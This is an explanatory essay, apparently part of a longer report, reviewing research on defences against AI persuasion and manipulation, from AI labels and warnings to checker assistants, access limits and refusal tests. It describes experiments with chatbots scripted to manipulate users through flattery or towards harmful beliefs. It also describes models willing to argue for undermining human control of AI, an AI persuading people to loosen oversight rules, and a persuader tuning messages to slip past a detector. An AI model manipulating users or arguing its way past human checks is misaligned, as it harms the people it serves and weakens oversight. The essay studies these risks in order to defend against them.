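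People also seem ready to act on a chatbot's advice, which might be sensible if the advice is good. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one 20-minute conversation. In their own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. Participants could flag any reply that seemed manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged any of the manipulative replies.

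Noticing manipulation may not be enough to resist it. Participants flagged the chatbot's flattery only 4 per cent of the time and followed 77 per cent of the recommendations that came with it. They flagged its claims to human feelings or experiences more often, 14 per cent of the time, but still followed 73 per cent of the recommendations that came with those claims.

### Labels that identify an AI

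The simplest warning is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. Experiments have not found that such labels make AI less persuasive.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), even though 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it. Calling the model an expert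 may have made the message more persuasive, but a plainer label was no better at reducing persuasion in a live conversation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran that test the week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no AI label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one before and during the chat. The most likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent said so afterwards, and almost 30 per cent of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

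A label might matter more where people would otherwise assume they were talking to a human, as on the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts. But in Gallegos and colleagues' study, readers who saw no label often didn't know who had written the message, and adding a label made no difference.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were labelled as human-written. The findings can be reconciled, because people can rate an argument lower because of its source and still be persuaded by the argument. *Sensed but Not Told* reports a similar split on social media, where labels on synthetic posts changed what people believed about AI's involvement but had little effect on whether they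 engaged with the posts.

### Warnings about what the AI is trying to do

Disclosing a chatbot's goal protects people from persuasion much better than a label alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed another group both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Support rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the others, and the reduction appeared on all 60 policies. People who saw the instructions kept engaging with the chatbot, writing slightly more messages than the unlabelled group. They also reported arguing back more in their own minds and judged the chat more manipulative.

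They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for it, which gives campaigns a good reason not to disclose their instructions honestly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Disclosure would also hurt honest campaigns, because it would make a truthful chatbot less persuasive.

A general warning doesn't depend on the persuader's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026; not yet peer reviewed) tested a short warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their starting position. Some read the warning first. In the second experiment, others read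 the warning and were also told which way the model would argue, but the extra information made no detectable difference.

Orchinik and Rand report the effect of warnings in two ways that seem inconsistent. When they averaged percentage reductions across topics, warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent. When they averaged the reductions in points, warnings cut it by 2.1 points, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point change without a warning. The two methods can differ this much because the change without a warning varies by topic, and a 2-point reduction is half of a 4-point change but only a sixth of a 12-point one. The headline claim that warnings remove about half of the effect is therefore less secure than it looks.

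The percentages may also understate the share of persuasion that the warning removed. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the model usually argued against people's starting position, some of the change without a warning was probably this drift rather than persuasion, and a warning would not prevent it.

Warnings did little in two earlier cases, the pop-ups about microtargeting and the dialogues in which conspiracy believers knew an AI would try to change their minds. The second result might be good news, because the believers were hearing mostly accurate evidence, and an ideal warning would make people resist misleading arguments while leaving them open to good ones. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but they did not test whether warned people could still learn from an accurate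 chatbot.

### Inoculation

Inoculation trains people to resist misleading arguments by first exposing them to weakened forms of those arguments. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A teacher might show pupils a weak argument that smoking is harmless and help them find the flaw, so that they are prepared for a stronger version later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found reliable benefits, including some resistance to arguments that the training had not covered. The average benefit in that meta-analysis was roughly 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

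Inoculation can also reach many people. In a field experiment, researchers showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as adverts to about 5.4 million YouTube users. A published analysis found that viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques within a day.

People can learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at judging what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

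The YouTube videos covered emotional language, false dilemmas and scapegoating. In experiments, AI has persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims. Someone who had learned to spot scapegoating might find nothing to object to in a conversation with 37 factual claims, even if a third of them were wrong. Training against AI would probably have to teach people how a selection of facts can mislead, which is much harder to turn into a simple rule.

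In an early test with live AI conversations, Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed some participants before the tasks on the kinds of manipulation they might meet. The briefing did not significantly reduce how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. But each of the five groups had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit.

### Assistants that check the conversation

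Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with warnings during the conversation. A second AI read the chatbot's replies, and when it detected manipulation, an animated dog alerted the user. People who received these alerts followed 53.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 per cent in the group without help. When the software also made people write a response to each alert, they followed 63.0 per cent, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups.

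*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest benefit so far. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money. The AI secretly steered them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging risky investments. After its third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the hidden motive it might serve.

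People moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without this help and 3.3 points with it. They confronted the AI about its motives in fewer than one in 20 of their messages, and in about 40 per cent they carried on without any resistance. Their opinion of the AI's ethics fell further than their intention to act on its advice did, so some people may have distrusted the AI while still planning to follow its advice.

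The experiment shows what a near-perfect detector could achieve, but nobody has built one. The manipulative AI chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the warning system read that choice directly. A real assistant would have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, two of them agreed only moderately about which replies were manipulative, and a language model's judgements barely matched theirs.

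False alarms would make the task harder still. Suppose that 10 replies in every 1,000 are manipulative, and that an assistant catches 9 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Only 9 of its roughly 58 alarms would be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, everyone talked to a manipulative AI, so a system that flagged every reply might have done nearly as well.

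An assistant can also correct false beliefs after a conversation, as one did after Costello and colleagues had an AI promote conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes the same procedure, in which conditions were favourable. The correcting AI received the whole conversation and the persuader's secret instructions, and participants had already confirmed that they understood they had probably heard false claims. More encouragingly, GPT-4o did all the correcting, even when a newer model had done the persuading, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the persuader if it knows what to look for.

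These trials don't show whether the protection lasts for months, and people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulative may report less change because they don't want to look gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suspect that people would get used to a disclosure they saw every day. An assistant that someone consulted about everything would become a trusted adviser, with the same opportunities to mislead as the politician's AI in the earlier example. A user might get some protection by running the checker on their own device, or at least getting it from a different company, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues intend.

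### Limits on access and identity

Platforms and institutions can protect people without making them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI needs access to places where people communicate, and that logins and identity checks already restrict that access. They expect these checks to become stricter as AI improves.

Ordinary vigilance also works better when people know who is speaking. A friend who lies to you risks losing your trust, while someone who controls a thousand anonymous accounts can abandon one and start again. One proposed remedy is a personhood credential, a digital certificate that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. If each person could use only one credential on a site, running a thousand accounts would require a thousand people to cooperate. But a credential can't prove that its holder wrote what they post, because they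 could paste in text from a chatbot.

Rules may achieve little without good enforcement, as the undetected accounts in the Zurich experiment showed. Identity checks also cannot do much about a chatbot that people choose to consult, since they already know it is an AI.

Institutions can also limit what one deceived person can do. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of his colleagues. If the firm had required a second person to confirm each payment by calling a known number, the fraudsters would have had to deceive that person too, or take over the phone line. British banks can now delay a suspicious payment for up to three extra days, which gives customers time to think and talk to someone else.

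Limits on what a persuaded person can do alone, such as requiring a second signature, are probably the most dependable protection against fraud and against an AI that tries to talk its way past a guard, because they work even if persuasion succeeds. They are much less useful in politics. A country can't ask voters to get a second signature before they change their minds, and few people would want a platform to decide which arguments reach them. No published trial seems to have tested any of these limits against a highly persuasive AI.

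### Whether models refuse to persuade

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful persuasion. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures how often models attempt it, but not whether they succeed. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with three language models. One is told to persuade, another plays a user with a starting belief, and a third judges whether the persuader's messages contain a real attempt. The test covers 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of kidnapping. Because no real person takes part, the researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people.

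In August 2025, most leading models would argue for conspiracy theories, and many would encourage serious crimes. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion on about 30 per cent of the most harmful topics. This was surprising because the same kinds of model almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime. Their developers seem to have trained them to refuse those requests but paid less attention to requests to persuade someone else to commit a crime.

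The near-total refusals by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in the February 2026 test show that developers can fix the problem if they choose to. However, the same models still agreed to argue for conspiracy theories, or for undermining human control of AI, at least 80 per cent of the time.

Google's record was less steady. After FAR.AI reported its first results, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more likely to refuse, and its rate of attempts fell to 35 per cent. But Gemini 3 Pro complied almost every time, so an improvement in one model may not carry over to its successor. Kowal and colleagues then removed two sentences from the instructions, one presenting the task as research and the other urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate was still 75 per cent. It fell to about 25 per cent when they set the model to reason for longer before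 answering.

Refusals are also easy to remove from a model that someone can retrain. The standard GPT-4o refused 10 to 40 per cent of requests on the most harmful topics, but almost never refused after FAR.AI trained it further on harmful examples. Refusals are a useful defence against casual misuse of a company's chatbot, but a weak one against a determined group with an open model. They also do little to limit ordinary political and commercial persuasion, which companies mostly allow.

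### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

In their safety frameworks, companies set out which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. OpenAI has changed its treatment of persuasion twice. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion and tracks three other areas of severe risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the company did not say which criteria persuasion fails to meet. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem but argues that OpenAI should still do its part.

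OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. It defines three tiers of capability for the other three, which are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control over AI. For manipulation, it defines no tiers, describes OpenAI's approach as "exploratory", and relies mainly on monitoring how people use a model after release.

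Monitoring makes some sense, because an influence operation may be easier to recognise from a pattern of accounts than from a test of one conversation. But it misses models that run on other people's computers, and OpenAI may not notice if its own assistant gradually shifts the views of millions of users who have done nothing suspicious.

Google has moved towards testing before release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* as a critical capability level, a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. The category remains in version 3.1, published in April 2026.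 The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers that version an improvement but says it still depends on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind (2026) also calls its manipulation level exploratory. Its researchers randomly assign people to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such instructions, or a comparison group with no AI. They then measure how often the model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than earlier models, but saw no evidence that its attempts worked better. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that Google had tested too few people to tell whether this was due to chance.

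A company's safety framework is a poor guide to how its models behave. Google had a formal threshold for manipulation when it released Gemini 3 Pro, yet that model was much less cautious than GPT-5.1, whose developer, OpenAI, had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

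## Whether defences would fall behind

Experiments on defences measure how well each one works against a particular persuader at a particular time. Whether AI would outrun those defences depends on how fast each side is changing. Defences could keep up even with an AI that was more persuasive than anyone alive, if they improved as quickly as it did. They could also fall behind a mediocre AI because more and more fraudsters were using it.

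### Why the number of attempts matters

The simplest measure of harm is a count:

successful attempts = attempts × success rate.

Suppose fraudsters send a million messages a year and one in 1,000 succeeds, so there are 1,000 victims. A new warning then halves the success rate, but cheap AI lets the fraudsters send ten times as many messages. One in 2,000 of the ten million messages now succeeds, so there are 5,000 victims, five times as many as before, even though the warning works.

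Over several years, the number of victims depends on whether attempts grow faster than their success rate falls. If attempts double every year and better defences cut the success rate by 30 per cent a year, the number of victims grows by 40 per cent a year (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). At that rate, 1,000 victims a year become about 2,700 after three years. If attempts then level off while defences keep improving at the same pace, the annual number falls back below 1,000 three years later. Attempts would probably level off eventually, because people have limited time to read messages.

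Adding more layers of defence can offset even an enormous rise in attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models hackers who have to get past several defences in a row. If each of n defences fails with probability p, independently of the others, an attack gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is then

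L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time keep the risk that any of five attacks succeeds to about 0.1 per cent. By the same formula, 13 such defences would keep the risk that low against 50 attacks, and 27 would do so against five million.

Persuasion is a harder case because the layers of defence are often not independent. If an official, her deputy and her lawyer all get their information from the same AI, one false report may fool all three. If that happened in one attempt in 1,000, a thousand attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and requiring more signatures from people who used the same AI would not lower that chance.

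The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. In Lohn's model of attackers who do learn, each defence stays broken once they get past it. Learning cuts the average number of attempts needed to get past the ten defences in the example from about 4,600 to about 13. Lohn's remedy is to detect attackers, since every attempt is a chance to catch them. When the defender catches an attacker in his model, the defender repairs everything that attacker had broken.

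### The case that defences lose

The argument that defences would lose starts from the fact that human minds change slowly, while developers release new models every few months. But people can become harder to fool without any change in their basic psychology. Most people now ignore emails from princes offering them millions, for example. Within minutes, a short warning about AI's motives also made people harder to persuade. What people learn about one kind of persuasion may not protect them from the next, so the slow pace of psychological change is a weakness only if new methods appear faster than people can warn each other about them.

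Institutions are also slow, and tend to act after harm has happened. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its rule that chatbots must identify themselves took effect in August 2026. By then, experiments had found that such disclosures do little to reduce persuasion.

The best reply is that many institutions limit persuasion even if nobody knows how it works. Cooling-off periods let customers cancel a purchase after the salesperson has gone. A secret ballot prevents a persuader from checking whether voters did as they promised. These protections predate AI, and they apply even to arguments nobody has heard before. Learning from past harm is also enough when the early cases are small, as when a few frauds prompt a bank to change its procedures. It fails when the first successful attempt at persuasion does irreversible damage, for example by getting a dangerous AI released.

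A persuader can also practise in private, which removes the protection that Lohn expects detection to provide. Banks and the police can't detect a fraudster testing 10,000 messages on a simulated audience, and the fraudster can then send only the best ones to real people.

However, messages that work on a simulated audience may fail on real people. Defenders can also run private tests and share what they find. Lohn points out that attackers would be reluctant to share widely, because defenders might be listening. But defenders, unlike attackers, need people's consent to test on them, and an experiment whose participants know they may be manipulated is a poor imitation of a real fraud.

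The most serious asymmetry is that people who have been persuaded may not know that a defence has failed. A bank usually notices when money is missing, but a person who has come to believe something false thinks they have learned something. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping task in which fewer than one in four people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products. People who don't notice have no reason to complain, so regulators and developers get no complaints that would prompt them to improve the defence.

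Other people can notice an AI's influence even when the person being persuaded does not. A colleague may ask why a manager has suddenly changed suppliers, and an auditor can compare the AI's recommendations with what an independent expert would have advised. Researchers can detect a shift in average opinion even if none of the participants notices it. These checks work best when a false belief eventually has visible consequences, as when an investment turns out to be worthless. They work worst in politics, where people who have changed their minds about immigration or taxes may never encounter a fact that shows they were misled.

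The argument that defences would fall behind is strongest for slow changes of opinion that nobody reports. It is fairly weak for fraud, because victims usually find out and banks have money at stake.

### Distrusting every AI

Distrusting AI in general could protect people from a persuader they don't understand. Orchinik and Rand's test gives this some support, since their general warning worked without describing what the AI would argue.

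Distrust also leads people to reject true claims, though, because most of what a good assistant tells them is true. If an AI makes 100 surprising claims, of which 90 are true, and its user accepts 40 per cent of them, true and false alike, the user ends up with 36 true beliefs and 4 false ones. Halving the acceptance rate leaves 18 true beliefs and 2 false ones, so the user avoids 2 errors but misses 18 truths. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a missed truth, which might be the case when someone is asked for a password but probably not when they ask which vaccine they need.

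An attacker may even want people to distrust everything. A government that has committed a massacre doesn't need people to believe its own account if it can make them doubt the photographs.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes also fears that people afraid of manipulation would let themselves and their children see only material that fits their existing ideology. In the extreme case, groups would resist outside persuaders but have no defence against their own leaders, and they would become isolated from each other and unable to cooperate or correct their own mistakes.

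*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who check everything fall behind. If so, competition also discourages distrust. This argument is strong for companies and perhaps for governments, but much weaker for voters, who lose nothing to a competitor by taking an extra week to decide.

A meta-analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 participants, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, found that training made people better at telling reliable from unreliable material without making them generally distrustful. Similarly, Orchinik and Rand's warning had no clear effect on trust in AI. But the inoculation evidence comes mainly from material such as posts and articles, and neither result shows that people can stay open to an honest chatbot while resisting a dishonest one that sounds the same.

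### Restricting access

Restricting access works however skilled the persuader is and however many attempts they make. If a bank accepts payment instructions only through its own app, all ten million messages a fraudster sends to its staff will fail. Defenders can also slow attackers down. Lohn notes that they can require a human to approve risky actions or lock an account after repeated failures, and that attackers who send fraudulent emails already have to wait for people to respond.

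The weakness of limiting an AI's access is that people may loosen the limits themselves. An assistant has access because its user wants help, and the user will usually give it more as it becomes more useful. A persuasive AI could also argue for looser rules. It might convince a manager that requiring a second signature is a waste of time, which would make every later attempt at persuasion easier. Limits on access are therefore most reliable when the people the AI talks to can't change them.

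### Defending with AI

Defenders can use AI as capable as the persuader's, and their task looks easier in some ways. An AI checker only has to raise a doubt, and it can read every message before the user acts.

But a better model may not help defenders much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a capability approaches a ceiling, having the best model brings little advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the capability inherently favours attack or defence. If persuasion has a low ceiling, a fraudster with a year-old open model will be nearly as persuasive as anyone. A defender's newer model will help only if it is better at spotting manipulation, which is a different skill from persuading.

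Manipulation is hard to spot partly because people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Smith and colleagues found this when two of them labelled the same replies. Developers can't easily train a detector to find something that experts can't consistently identify.

AI built for defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. A manipulation detector has the same problem. A persuader with a copy could generate many versions of a message and send the most persuasive one that the detector didn't flag. A company could keep its detector secret, but then users and outside researchers couldn't check whether it was fair.

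Defenders may become persuaders too. In one of Barnes's scenarios, technology companies use AI to reply to misinformation and keep adjusting the replies to make them more effective. In practice, this is very close to training an AI to persuade people of whatever the authorities believe. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate content. Several independent checkers, whose errors users can compare, therefore make more sense than one that everyone relies on.

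AI-assisted defence might still keep up where the persuader's claims can be checked. A program can look up whether a company is registered or whether a quoted report exists, and it doesn't have to decide whether the message is manipulative. These checks help much less when every stated fact is true and the persuader deceives by leaving things out.

### Rival persuaders and honest ones

Equally persuasive rivals can cancel each other out, as two election campaigns using the same AI might. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer opponents. If so, AI could become much more persuasive without giving any one side more power.

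Competing persuaders only cancel each other out if someone has a reason to argue the other side. A pensioner talking to a fraudster hears no rival case, and neither does a lonely person whose chatbot discourages them from seeing friends. Rival advertisers don't cancel each other out either. Ten car companies may argue about which car to buy, but none will spend money persuading people to keep the one they have.

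If two evenly matched sides use the same AI supplier, the supplier could still favour one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass from the people who use persuasive AI to the companies that build it, even if every user has equal access. People would notice if a supplier's model refused to argue for certain positions, but they might miss it arguing for them slightly less well. If the model moved people by 12.9 points for one campaign and by 10 per cent less for the other, the first would gain a net 1.3 points among people who heard both. Each campaign would see that its own chatbot worked and would be unlikely to compare it with its opponent's.

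A supplier could also stage the disagreement. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an experiment with 480 participants recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, a second AI objected to the persuader's arguments and later gave in, and participants tended to follow it. Someone who watches an AI drop its objections may feel that the argument has passed a test, even when the same company scripted both sides.

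Using models from different companies would reduce this risk. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding a large shared memory through which copies of one AI could coordinate across a government. It says this would probably not be enough, because a person who sees two trusted AIs disagree might pick a favourite or stop trusting both. That may be true of a busy politician, but the disagreement is still a signal to look more closely, and a user of only one AI would not get that signal.

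Honest persuaders may have an advantage because true claims survive checking. Requiring GPT-4o to be accurate weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories far more than its arguments against them. Liars also have to keep their stories consistent, while people who independently report what they saw tend to agree with each other without trying.

This advantage depends on someone checking, which participants in the policy conversations had little reason to do. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* also gives the example of tobacco executives, who kept saying that smoking was safe despite the evidence. Most people took decades to accept that smoking kills, and many smokers died in the meantime. Even if people eventually accept the truth, they may do so too late to affect a vote or a war. The advantage also doesn't help with questions that facts can't settle, such as how much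 a country should give up to protect future generations.

### Three ways to be outrun

People who argue about whether defences would fall behind may have different harms in mind. Debates about hacking have the same problem. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the "balance" between attackers and defenders can mean how likely attacks are, how much damage they do, or how much each side spends. The paper questions how useful it is to ask which side the balance favours.

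"Outrunning" human defences could mean that successful attempts at persuasion keep increasing, that people lose their ability to judge for themselves, or that an AI gains control over a few people who make crucial decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, fraud might double in a country whose citizens reason as well as ever, or an AI might win over one general while everyone else becomes harder to fool.

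Successful attempts are the easiest to track, at least for fraud. UK Finance, a trade association for British banks, publishes annual losses from scams in which customers send the money themselves. These losses fell from about £583 million in 2021 to about £451 million in 2024, even as language models became widely available. Fraud losses reported to the US Federal Trade Commission roughly doubled over the same period, to about $12.5 billion. The two series cover different kinds of fraud, so they don't prove that British defences are better, but the British figures show that losses don't have to rise.

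Neither series can show whether AI persuasion is outrunning defences, because neither reliably records whether an AI did the persuading or how many attempts failed. A more useful series would count attempts and successes separately and note which involved AI. Banks and telephone companies hold parts of this information, but nobody seems to combine and publish it.

The nearest equivalent in politics is a survey that interviews the same people over several years. Barnes cites a finding that about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. A sharp rise in that rate would be worth investigating, though a recession or an unusual candidate could also cause it.

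To detect a lasting loss of judgement, researchers would have to test every year how well people can tell true claims from misleading ones without help, using new claims each time. They would also need to compare people who use AI heavily with similar people who don't. No such long-running series seems to exist. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds' media and AI literacy in 2029, but a single test can't show whether people's judgement is changing over time.

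The closest evidence so far comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might disempower users. Examples include confirming a user's belief that others are persecuting them and writing personal messages that the user then seems to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations but were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time.

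That trend is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that users' judgement is declining. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could disempower someone and did not test whether users later reasoned any worse. The trend may also partly reflect users bringing more personal problems to Claude. Perhaps most worryingly, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trained its models on those ratings could make the problem worse while its customers became more satisfied. Barnes, however, notes that most past fears about a decline in people's ability to reason have turned out to be wrong, so it would be a mistake to assume the worst from one upward trend.

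The hardest outcome to monitor is an AI winning over a few decisive people, because it would barely change population averages. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning over each of 200 senior officials, and the chances were independent, it would have about an 87 per cent chance of winning over at least one, but a national survey would not detect this. Counting known cases would be little better, since successes would be rare and an official who had been won over may never realise it. If the chance of a serious case doubled from 1 per cent a year to 2 per cent, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in 20 years.

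A government could learn more by testing its own staff. Many organisations already send their employees mock phishing emails and record who clicks. Officials could agree in advance to occasional tests in which an AI they use recommends something subtly against their department's interest. By repeating the tests every year with the latest models, testers could see whether officials and the colleagues who check their work were catching more of the bad recommendations or fewer. No government seems to publish results from such tests, and a government whose staff did badly would have good reason to keep the results secret.
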